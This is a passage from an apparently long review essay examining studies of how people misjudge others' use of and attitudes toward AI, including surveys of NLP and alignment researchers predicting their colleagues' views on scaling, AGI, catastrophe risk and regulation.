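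Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car and choose between two lanes with different obstacles. Participants generally spared the larger number of virtual people, and the experiment included a condition involving self-sacrifice. This suggests that people act on the moral view they express in surveys, at least when nobody can get hurt, but it reveals little about which car they would buy.

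### AI in other people's messages

Few of the people in these surveys had ever ridden in a self-driving car. In *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied AI that alters messages between people, which is closer to everyday life. It might rewrite an email, make a voice sound happier or improve someone's face on a video call.

In August 2021, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 477 UK adults. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 3.73 and their own at 2.80. Each person answered both questions, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. In August 2022, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 765 US adults to rate either their own use or other people's. The gap remained. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 71.41 for others and 40.44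 for oneself.

The US participants also rated how acceptable the use would be, and here the difference was much smaller, at 57.64 for others and 52.85 for oneself. People applied slightly stricter standards to themselves than to others, a difference that can exist without anyone being mistaken.

The 31-point gap in likelihood is harder to interpret, much like the gap between how much Chicago students say they use AI and how much they say their peers do. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023), a preprint of the same research, concluded that people overestimate how much others use these tools. The published article drops this claim and acknowledges that the researchers had no data on others' actual use. Dropping it seems right, since participants may have understated their own likely use, or answered "very likely" about "others" because they were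 sure that some people would use the tools.

Both surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a later online experiment with 647 people, 46% said they had used generative AI to write messages. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40 and the 71, because those are average ratings and Purcell and colleagues also asked about voice and video.

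The preprint also concluded that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. A 10-point increase in acceptability went with a 7.8-point increase in likelihood of use among participants rating themselves, but only a 3.4-point increase among those rating others. But people predicting what strangers will do should give less weight to their own standards, since the strangers may not share them, so the weaker relationship doesn't show that participants thought badly of anyone.

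If people do overestimate how much others use AI, publishing accurate usage figures would probably narrow the gap in likelihood. It would not directly change the standards people set for themselves, and it might not change how they read the messages they receive. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, people thought less of senders when they knew that AI had written the message, but formed overly positive impressions when they didn't know. Apparently, people can believe that AI-written messages are common without suspecting the one they are reading.

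### The support-adoption gap

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 US adults about chatbots and robots that respond to people's feelings and situations. The researchers combined four situations with three types of agent (a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot that a person controls remotely) to make 12 scenarios. In one situation, the agent alerts you when an elderly parent falls. In another, it notices that you are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. For each scenario, participants rated whether they would seek out the service for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it.

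Participants rated their gladness for others higher than their own willingness to seek the service, by an average of 0.20 after the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one point on the five-point scale participants used. The researchers call this difference a *support-adoption gap*. It appeared in every scenario and ranged from 0.14 to 0.23.

The gap may have little to do with AI. As the researchers note, people may not seek out a service simply because they don't need it. Someone with healthy young parents has no use for a fall alert but can still be glad that other families have one. The question also specified others "who wanted to use it", which makes it hard to disagree without seeming mean. The survey didn't include a service without AI for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap is specific to AI. The researchers also don't treat their 200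 participants as representative of the US public.

The support-adoption gap differs from the car dilemma because nobody is trying to benefit from others' sacrifice. A person who declines the fall alert doesn't make it less useful to the family next door. She also hasn't misjudged what that family wants, so correcting people's beliefs about what others want wouldn't close the gap. Familiarity with AI might narrow it. Among the quarter of participants who rated their own AI literacy lowest, the gap was 0.24 (0.69 for others and 0.45 for themselves), while among the highest quarter it was 0.17 (0.89 and 0.72).

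A poll showing that most people are glad a product exists could easily mislead a company that wants to know how many will use it. Mathur and colleagues recommend asking about support and personal adoption separately.

### The third-person effect

Communication researchers use the term *third-person effect* for people's tendency to think media influence others more than themselves. It usually concerns influence that people would rather not admit to, such as that of propaganda. When the influence is welcome, the pattern can reverse into a *first-person effect*, in which people think they benefit most.

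*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse pattern for ChatGPT in a national survey of 1,004 people in the United States. Respondents tended to believe they would benefit more than others from ChatGPT's positive influence. They also thought they were better able than others to use it critically, ethically and efficiently.

People can't all be better than average, so some are probably mistaken, though the mistake may be about themselves rather than others. The gap in perceived ability was related to how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew, which suggests that many overrated themselves. If so, telling them how capable other users are would correct only part of the error. Testing them and showing them their scores might do more.

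Survey respondents who rated their own ability to handle ChatGPT further above other people's were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of programmes to teach people about the technology. One might expect people who think others can't handle ChatGPT to favour regulation, but perhaps they saw it as a restriction on themselves and education as something for everyone else. The survey can't show whether their sense of superiority led to these views, since people who dislike regulation may have other reasons to feel confident about using ChatGPT.

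### Using a product one would rather nobody had

A student might open Instagram every day, wish nobody had it, and correctly believe that her friends will keep using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) calls this a *product market trap*, where people use a product because others do, although they would be better off if nobody used it.

The economists tested this with US college students, using real payments and a method designed to get people to reveal what a product is worth to them. For TikTok and, in a separate experiment, Instagram, they asked active users three things:

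1. How much would they have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs?
2. How much would they have to be paid if all participating students at their university were also being paid to deactivate?
3. Would they want the accounts of all participating students, including their own, to be deactivated, and how much would they pay for this or need to be paid to accept it?

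The researchers said the mass deactivation would go ahead if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment required to leave if other participants also leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants to leave | $28 | $10 |

By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. In a 2024 draft, those shares fell to 60% and 46%, and the amounts users would pay fell to $24 and $6, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's newsletter article *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the version published in the American Economic Review, reaches the same overall conclusion.

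The TikTok figures in the table show how the trap works. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth minus $28. Leaving on her own would make her another $59 worse off, at minus $87. So she stays, even though she would pay to have TikTok disappear. She doesn't have to misjudge anyone to end up in this position, and the economists point out that a trap can arise even when everyone's expectations are fully rational.

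Answers to the second question suggest how much better information could help. About 70% of users on each platform still wanted to be paid to leave even if the others left, so they weren't staying only because they expected everyone else to stay. Any of them who also wished the platform gone were in a prisoner's dilemma, and would have needed a rule or agreement that bound everyone, themselves included. The other 30% would have left without payment if the others left, which is closer to an assurance game. Learning that many classmates felt the same way might have helped them to organise. The true share could be higher than 30%, because the mass deactivation would have removed only some of each student's contacts.

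Mistaken beliefs may also make the trap worse. The researchers found that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. Some students may overestimate how left out they would feel, and learning that others had left without regret could make it easier for them to leave.

These results may underrepresent the most attached users, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and some refused because they didn't want to miss out. Students in the Instagram experiment also thought the mass deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening. But the same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, which suggests that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies. In a policy summary, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) limit the claim to the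 college students in their experiment.

The economists also asked US consumers whether they would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every year or every other year. Among iPhone owners, 91% preferred every other year. The question was hypothetical, but the answers show that people can buy a company's products and still want it to release them less often.

Nobody appears to have run the deactivation experiment with AI chatbots. A trap seems most likely where people use them to compete. Suppose a university course gives an A to the best 20% of essays, and a chatbot improves every essay by the same amount. If all the students use it, nobody's rank changes, and they may all learn less. A student who gave it up on her own would lose marks, even if an anonymous poll showed that the whole class wished chatbots didn't exist. A supervised exam without computers would solve the problem for everyone.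 Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner isn't competing with anybody, so they have no such reason to want other people's chatbots gone.

Researchers could test this by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a term while their classmates kept using them. They could then ask how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole class to give up chatbots. Having students guess their classmates' answers would also show how many of those who want the whole class to stop think they are the only ones.

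## Whether people misjudge how others feel about AI

A student may think that all her classmates use AI and that most of them disapprove of it. She can see some of their use but has to guess what they approve of, and she could be right about one and wrong about the other. Few studies have checked guesses about approval. The most direct one suggests that people underestimate how much others like AI, though some of the other evidence suggests the opposite.

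### Underestimating enthusiasm

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (*Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, 2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. They consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes towards AI were, and this reduced their own intentions to adopt it.

The article describes the effects as medium-sized, which in psychology usually means a difference between two groups of about half a standard deviation. If an experiment splits 250 people evenly into two groups and finds a difference of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter to three quarters of a standard deviation, so the true effect could be fairly small or fairly large. The article combines four studies, which gives a more precise estimate but doesn't remove an error that they all share. For example,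 if participants in every study exaggerated how keen they were on AI, other people's guesses would look too low in all four.

A survey on its own also can't show that beliefs about others affect intentions. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf et al., 2026) notes that students who don't know how a programming partner uses AI may judge by their own use. Through the same false consensus effect, people who dislike AI may assume that others do too, and their dislike may also make them unwilling to use it. Beliefs about others and intentions would then be correlated even if the beliefs had no influence on the intentions. An experiment can avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen participants that others like AI. That would show that such beliefs can change intentions, but not that people outside the laboratory hold mistaken ones.

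Two other beliefs, perceived risk and outcome efficacy (roughly, whether using AI will bring the result one wants), mediated part of the effect in the article. So participants may not only have feared disapproval but also taken others' dislike of AI as evidence that it doesn't work well or isn't safe. People who reason this way aren't falsifying their preferences, because they really would rather not use AI. A list experiment would reveal no hidden enthusiasm among them, but accurate information about others' attitudes might still change their minds.

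A few hundred participants can be enough to show that a psychological process exists, but they are too few to measure how badly people across a country or profession misjudge each other's feelings about AI. People who intend to adopt AI also may not go on to do so.

### Colleagues and supervisors

At work, people mostly learn what others think of AI by watching how those others act. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) tested whether it matters if people are watching colleagues or a supervisor.

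The researchers gave 245 UK participants a story about a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. She can get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied whether she observes her colleagues or her superior, which kind of help they usually choose, and whether she follows their example. In every version, the client is disappointed with her report. Participants rated how much regret they would feel in her place, from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages, combining the versions about colleagues and superiors.

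| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| She asks the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| She asks the AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Seeing others use AI lowered regret about using it by about 0.4 points but barely changed regret about asking the human analyst. Even when using AI was the norm, participants regretted using it more than they regretted going against the norm and asking the analyst. In earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, whether a choice was the norm mattered more than whether it involved AI, and people who used AI where this was normal even came to prefer it. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest the results may differ because the earlier experiments involved medical decisions and sports bets, where more was at stake.

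Regret was 0.16 points higher when the norm came from a superior, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.36, so the true difference could still be fairly important, given that going against the norm at all added only 0.25 points. The researchers also think the two versions of the story may have seemed too similar, because it did little to stress the superior's status.

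The story told participants what others did, so this experiment doesn't measure misperception. But it suggests that a new employee who wrongly thinks her colleagues avoid AI would expect to feel more regret about using it than if she knew the truth, and one who overestimates their use would expect to feel less. The story also covered only a descriptive norm, as the researchers deliberately left out whether anyone approved.

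### When the fear is accurate

People may have good reason to think that others disapprove of their using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *PNAS*, found that people expect others to judge them harshly for using AI at work, and that observers do. An employee who hides her use of AI may therefore be right about what her colleagues think. This would not be pluralistic ignorance, and telling her their views would give her no reason to be more open.

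Other research also finds some disapproval. Purcell and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to accept the same advice on improving their performance when it was labelled as coming from AI. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that Purcell and colleagues' own participants viewed open AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. So an employee who hides her AI use to avoid a penalty may face a larger one if her colleagues find out.

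People can be right that others will think less of them for using AI but wrong about how much. Suppose observers rate an employee's competence at 7 out of 10 if she works without AI and 6 if she uses it. If she expects a 6, she is right. If she expects a 4, she thinks the penalty is three times as large as it is. To find out whether accurate or exaggerated expectations are more common, researchers would have to ask employees to predict how observers will rate a piece of work, and then compare the predictions with the observers' ratings of the same work.

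People could underestimate how enthusiastic others are about AI, as in the 2026 article, and still be right to fear being judged for using it. A person who likes AI may think less of a colleague who uses it for something he is supposed to do himself. She might be happy for him to translate an email with a chatbot but not to write a performance review with one.

Managers seem to make the opposite mistake. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of individual contributors (staff who don't manage anyone) said they were. The 76% is the share of executives who called employees enthusiastic, not their estimate of how many employees were, so the 45-point difference doesn't measure how far executives misjudged their staff. Still, many executives were probably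 too optimistic.

Executives' optimism about how their staff feel is compatible with the finding that people underestimate their peers' enthusiasm, since executives were judging their staff rather than their peers. For example, if half of a company's staff are enthusiastic about AI, staff may guess that only 35% of their colleagues are, while executives guess 75%. This could easily happen if staff exaggerate their enthusiasm in front of management and complain about AI to each other.

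### High use, low approval?

These findings might be consistent if people overestimate how much others use AI but underestimate how much others approve of it. The Chicago students, who estimated their peers' use at about 90% but called AI use lazy, could be an example.

Evidence is mixed on whether people overestimate others' use of AI. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) surveyed students on computing and engineering courses before a class exercise on generative AI. About 75% said they used it for homework at least occasionally, and 32% said they did so moderately or very often. 85% thought at least half of their peers used it for homework, and 50% thought at least three quarters did. The researchers concluded that students underestimate their peers' use.

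That conclusion holds only if occasional use counts. The true figure is then just above three quarters, and half of the students guessed too low, though many may have been only a few points off. If "using" AI for homework means using it moderately or very often, the true figure is 32%, and the 85% of students who guessed 50% or more were much too high. The question didn't specify how often a peer had to use AI, so the same answers could show an error in either direction.

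Contractor and Reyes (2025) found in *Generative AI in Higher Education* that over 80% of students at a selective US college were using AI for academic work within two years of ChatGPT's release. Like the figures from Harvard and elsewhere, this suggests that the Chicago students' guess of 90% may not have been far off.

The table puts the main findings side by side.

| Source | What people judged | How accurate they were |
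|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago survey | Fellow students' use | Too high, unless students hid their own use |
| Purcell and colleagues | Others' use of AI in messages | Unknown, because there was no record of actual use |
| *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* | Peers' use for homework | Too low or too high, depending on what counts as use |
| *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* | Others' positive attitudes | Too low |
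| Lovich and colleagues | Employees' enthusiasm, as judged by executives | Probably too high |
| Reif, Larrick and Soll | The penalty for using AI at work | Right about the direction |

It is also unclear why people would make both errors at once. If people hide their AI use because they fear disapproval, others should underestimate how common it is rather than overestimate it. Something else would have to make use conspicuous, such as a few heavy users or essays obviously written by a chatbot. And people who see a lot of use might be expected to infer that others approve of it, as the Princeton students seem to have done with drinking.

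People may not take others' use of AI as a sign of approval if they think those others use it reluctantly. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, argue that anxiety about falling behind can drive people to adopt technologies with uncertain consequences. Their experiments asked over 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to an unrestricted AI tool for education. The title of BFI's research brief on the experiments states the main conclusion: *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025). A parent who buys the tool only because other families have it might well suspect that those families bought it for the same reason, and could then believe that everyone uses AI but hardly anyone is happy about it.

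The reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from different people judging different things. Testing it properly means asking the same people about both use and approval. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025), two economists at the University of Technology Sydney, planned to do this with 200 Australian students, half of them women. The students would report their own use of generative AI and their attitudes to it. They would also guess what percentage of their peers use it, how their peers view it morally, and what employers think of it. Those whose guesses came closest to the averages would receive a bonus.

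In the second stage, the economists planned to tell half of another 300 students how much employers value AI skills. They would measure how much AI the students planned to use, how much they would pay for an AI training course, and whether they considered the "shadow use" of AI in their studies morally acceptable. An earlier version of the plan gave peers' AI use as an example of what students might be told about. The economists chose employers based on the first-stage results, perhaps because beliefs about employers looked more important or more mistaken than beliefs about peers.

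The study's entry in a public registry of economics experiments, last updated in November 2025, contains no results, and none appear to have been published since. The first stage should be more informative on this question than the second, which includes a list experiment with only 75 students per list in each half of the sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, as in the earlier example of an AI company, the 95% confidence interval for each half would extend about 29 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the list experiment could detect only a very large amount of concealment.

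### Support for rules and safety measures

All of these studies concern using AI. No published study appears to have asked people to estimate how many others support AI regulation, safety testing or slower development. Such estimates could be compared with polls of people's own views. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI.

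The closest substitute is a study of policies to protect future generations. In *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans in July 2024 whether they supported 20 such proposals, including reports by Congress on the long-term impact of legislation, a retirement age of 75 for federal judges, and a shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy. None was about AI. A few weeks later, another 1,000 Americans estimated what percentage of the public supported each proposal.

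Actual support for the proposals ranged from 70% to 87%. People underestimated it for every proposal, by between 28 and 46 points, and Democrats and Republicans made errors of similar size. Across all the proposals, actual support averaged about 80%, but the average guess was about 41%, so on average people thought a clear majority was a minority. Respondents who answered 50 because they were unsure can't explain an average below 50%.

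The size of the gap may partly reflect how the researchers counted support. The scale had six points and no neutral option, so people with no real opinion had to choose a side, and anyone who "somewhat" supported a proposal counted as a supporter. For example, 87% of respondents supported a committee to ensure that the government spends money on future generations honestly and successfully, which is hard to oppose. People estimating support for this committee might have counted only those who actively wanted one. The researchers also chose the 20 most popular proposals from a list of 50, so the study can't show whether people would underestimate support for unpopular proposals by as much.

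A related survey found a smaller error. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans how many future generations, from 0 to 50, the government should consider when making laws. The average answer was about 16, while another 499 people's average guess of that figure was about 13. Across this and two similar questions, the error was between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call small. The article mentions that people might push to curb the development of dangerous AI if they knew how widely others share their concern, but it doesn't measure support for such a policy.

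In the earlier study, Law and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to explain their government's inaction by assuming that the public doesn't care than by concluding that the political system isn't working. Someone who sees few laws on AI might similarly infer that few voters want them. The researchers also suggest that if people rarely discuss policies for future generations, they may have little to base their guesses about what others think on. AI is often in the news, but most people have presumably never discussed mandatory safety tests with their neighbours.

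On the other hand, people who underestimate how much others like AI might overestimate how many want to restrict it. For example, in a town where 60% of residents like AI and 80% want companies to test it before release, a resident who thinks only 45% like it may picture a hostile public and guess that 90% want testing. Another resident who also thinks only 45% like AI may guess that just 50% want testing, because she has heard many complaints about AI but no demands for testing. Both underestimate how many of their neighbours like AI, but one overestimates support for testing and the other underestimates it. The 2026 article therefore can't be used to predict whether people overestimate or underestimate support for safety measures.

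## What AI researchers think their colleagues and the public believe

A PhD student in AI may avoid a topic because she expects reviewers to dislike it, and someone who fears an AI catastrophe may keep quiet because he expects people to laugh. At least two surveys have checked AI researchers' guesses about their colleagues, and in both, some guesses were accurate and others were badly wrong. Arguments about whether safety researchers misjudge the public have mostly relied on anecdotes.

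### Predicting a whole field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced the language models behind chatbots. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each. They also predicted what percentage of active NLP researchers, defined as those who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the past three years, would agree at least weakly with each statement.

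Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were active in this sense, or about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. The results cover only those 327, of whom 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. More than half (58%) lived in the United States, and about three quarters followed or posted about NLP on Twitter.

The table shows some of the largest errors and the statements closest to AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but Michael and colleagues deliberately let respondents use their own definitions.

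| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted to agree | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Better data and more accurate models can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
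| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | −16 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | −6 |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |

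The scaling statement is extreme, and some respondents may instead have predicted how many colleagues were keen on scaling in general. But the same pattern appeared with a milder statement. Respondents predicted that 58% would agree that the field focuses too much on scaling up models, and 72% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models at the time didn't reflect what most NLP researchers thought. If so, the error resembles the one at Vassar, where students judged the whole college by its most visible liberals.

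Respondents were much more accurate about their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe. On average, they did not underestimate how many colleagues took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. This suggests that AI researchers did not share a worry that each thought was rare, at least in this field in 2022.

However, because opinion on AGI was divided almost evenly, the close match can't show whether respondents knew their colleagues' views or were guessing. They predicted by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. If everyone had known that exactly 58% of the field agreed that AGI should be a priority, they would all have chosen 40–60%, and the average prediction would have been 50%. If everyone had picked the middle range because they had no idea, the average would also have been 50%.

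An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. In a 2022 preprint of the research, Michael and colleagues report that 31% of respondents thought at most a fifth of the field would support regulation, when 41% did. The other respondents must have averaged about 46% for the overall prediction to reach 35%. The large underestimates by the 31% might matter if they led those respondents to keep quiet. Few studies ask people to estimate others' support for AI rules. This one did, though it asked researchers in one field rather than the public.

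The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions missed by an average of 21 points, slightly more than any less confident group. Respondents earned nothing for accurate predictions, since the survey team gave $10 to charity for each respondent regardless of what they predicted.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have guessed closer to 50% when they were unsure. By the earlier formula, such guesses could account for the entire 30-point error about scaling only if 91% of respondents had no idea and the rest were right on average. They can't explain the errors about linguistics, because actual agreement was at least 50% and the average predictions were lower than that. Half of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, but the average prediction was 38%. And 61% thought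 at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science, compared with an average prediction of 42%. At least some respondents must have thought the field was less interested in linguistics than the people who answered the survey were.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Respondents were predicting the views of several thousand people, but their predictions could be checked against the answers of only 327 of them. If about 49% of the researchers who didn't take part believed in scaling, the true figure for the whole group would be the predicted 47% rather than the survey's 17%.

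For 47% of the field to accept the scaling statement but only 17% of respondents to do so, people who rejected it would need to be more than four times as likely to answer the survey as those who accepted it. In a field of 6,000 researchers, for example, 2,820 would accept the statement and 3,180 would reject it. If 2% of the first group and 8.6% of the second took the survey, there would be about 330 respondents, of whom 17% accepted the statement.

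A difference that large seems unlikely in a survey that covered so many topics, but a smaller one is quite possible. If those who rejected the statement were twice as likely to answer, true support was about 29%, and the error was 18 points rather than 30.

Comparing academics with industry researchers partly tests whether the mix of respondents explains the prediction errors. In the preprint, 85% of academics and 68% of industry researchers wanted NLP to draw more on other disciplines. Both figures are well above the predicted 53%, so no mixture of the two groups could make the prediction correct. The result is less certain for the statement that private firms have too much influence on the field. Overall, 77% agreed and the average prediction was 61%, but agreement was 82% among academics and only 58% among industry researchers. If half of the field worked in industry, about 70% would agree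 overall, and the error would shrink from 16 points to 9.

This check assumes that the academics who answered resemble those who didn't, and likewise for industry. They may not, since people sometimes decline a survey because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a different survey, on the risks of advanced AI. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who see AI as an existential threat. If many researchers decline for the same reason, such a survey will overstate how worried the field is, and anyone who correctly predicted a less worried field will seem to have underestimated their colleagues' concern.

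The same doubt applies to the accurate predictions in the NLP survey. If worried researchers were more likely than others to answer, fewer than 36% of the field took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and respondents overestimated their colleagues' worry. If worried researchers were less likely to answer, respondents underestimated it.

Michael and colleagues chose not to adjust their results to match the field's makeup because they had no reliable figures for it, and because they had so few respondents from Asia that giving them more weight would mostly have amplified noise. A better design would survey a random sample of authors and follow up until most had answered. A cheaper one would describe the survey sample to respondents and ask them to predict that group's answers.

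### Alignment researchers on one another

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them and about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements, and then how much they thought their community "as a whole" agreed. AE Studio published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

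Alignment researchers predicted that their community would see progress on alignment as incompatible with progress on capabilities, which makes AI systems more powerful. In fact, respondents leaned fairly strongly against this view. They also generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer but also easier to sell, which could speed up development.

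This finding might interest a researcher who holds back useful results because she expects her colleagues to disapprove. But "mutually exclusive" is a strong phrase, and someone who thinks alignment and capabilities work often conflict could still reject it. Two respondents also found the wording unclear. AE Studio interprets the result to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing too quickly for alignment work to add much, but respondents could see the two as compatible for other reasons, such as thinking that some alignment research has no effect on capabilities.

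Most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. They were accurate about which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because those preferences show in the projects people choose.

The question format can exaggerate these errors. When asked for the view of the community "as a whole", people who know what most members think may all give that view, as with the "average student" in the Chicago survey. This can make a majority look bigger but can't turn it into a minority, so it doesn't explain why researchers were wrong about which view most of their colleagues held on capabilities and on AGI within five years. AE Studio suggests that future surveys could ask people to predict the whole distribution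 of answers.

The effective altruists overestimated their community's enthusiasm for work on AI risk. On a five-point scale of how promising the work was, they rated it 3.84 on average but predicted an average of 4.43. AE Studio notes that the predictions matched the movement's spending more closely than members' actual opinions did, and suggests that people may have mistaken large funders' priorities for the community's. This is plausible, since grants are public and members mostly keep their doubts to themselves.

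In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio says it also asked for predictions about the same statements, but its write-up doesn't compare predicted with actual support for this one. The anonymised data are public, so someone could make that comparison, which would show fairly directly whether safety researchers underestimate each other's support for slowing down.

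Non-response is a problem here too, and it is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on two online forums. One reader, who had abandoned the survey partway through, suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample were receiving funding for their work, that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and that respondents came from organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it less likely that the sample was mostly beginners, although a company could be listed even if only one respondent came from it.

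A more recent poll by CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, shows how much results can depend on who answers. CaML put the same questions to a panel of 14 researchers and to readers of an effective altruism forum. One question was whether, at the margin, preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale matters more than preventing it from causing extinction or a similar catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2. A prediction that "the alignment community" would disagree would have been correct for the readers but not for the panel. CaML acknowledges that its panel was unusually interested in suffering and in animals.

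CaML asked people only for their own views, so its poll can't show whether the errors from 2022 and 2024 persist. They may well not, because ChatGPT and its successors have since given NLP researchers much more evidence about what scaling can do, and alignment researchers who thought in early 2024 that AGI was more than five years away may have changed their minds.

### Whether the public is ready to hear about severe risks

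Andrew Critch is an AI safety researcher who worked until around 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In a comment on Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), he argued that many of his colleagues had underestimated the public for years.

Critch thinks the basic worry about AI is simple: if we build things smarter than us, they can outsmart us and cause us trouble. He writes that Uber drivers, academics and people at social events had no difficulty understanding this when he explained it. Yet the communities in which he discussed AI risk often assumed that only a small, select group could. Critch suspects that this assumption led them to plan more drastic actions than they would have considered if they had expected sensible help from outsiders. One example is the idea that whoever first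 builds a very powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

If Critch is right, these communities misjudged a group they didn't belong to, like the executives who overestimated their employees' enthusiasm for AI. This wouldn't be pluralistic ignorance, but it could do just as much harm. A safety researcher who thinks voters can't understand the problem has little reason to work on a law that needs their support.

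Some of Critch's readers denied that they had made this mistake. One agreed that outsiders might recognise the risk but questioned what they would do next, since many people who become convinced that AI will be powerful help to build it. Another pointed out that it is also remarkably easy to convince people that aliens regularly visit Earth. On this view, many listeners who say they are worried about AI haven't changed what they expect to happen, and those who have may still support policies that make things worse.

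Part of the dispute is about what the public would do rather than what it thinks. Critch's conversations are evidence about whether people can follow the argument, but his critics mostly doubt whether those people would then act usefully. A poll showing that 80% of the public were worried about an AI catastrophe would support Critch on the first point and leave the second open.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI claims that listeners respond very differently to someone who seems ashamed of worrying about AI than to someone who treats the worry as sensible and widely supported, because people are good at picking up social cues. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at departing from the consensus for evidence that others would react badly.

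If Soares is right, a mistaken belief about the public could sustain itself. Suppose a policy adviser wrongly expects a legislator to find the idea of an AI catastrophe ridiculous. She brings it up with an apology and a nervous laugh, and the legislator takes his cue from her and doesn't take it seriously. She leaves more convinced that legislators aren't ready to hear about it, though he might have been interested if she had expected him to be.

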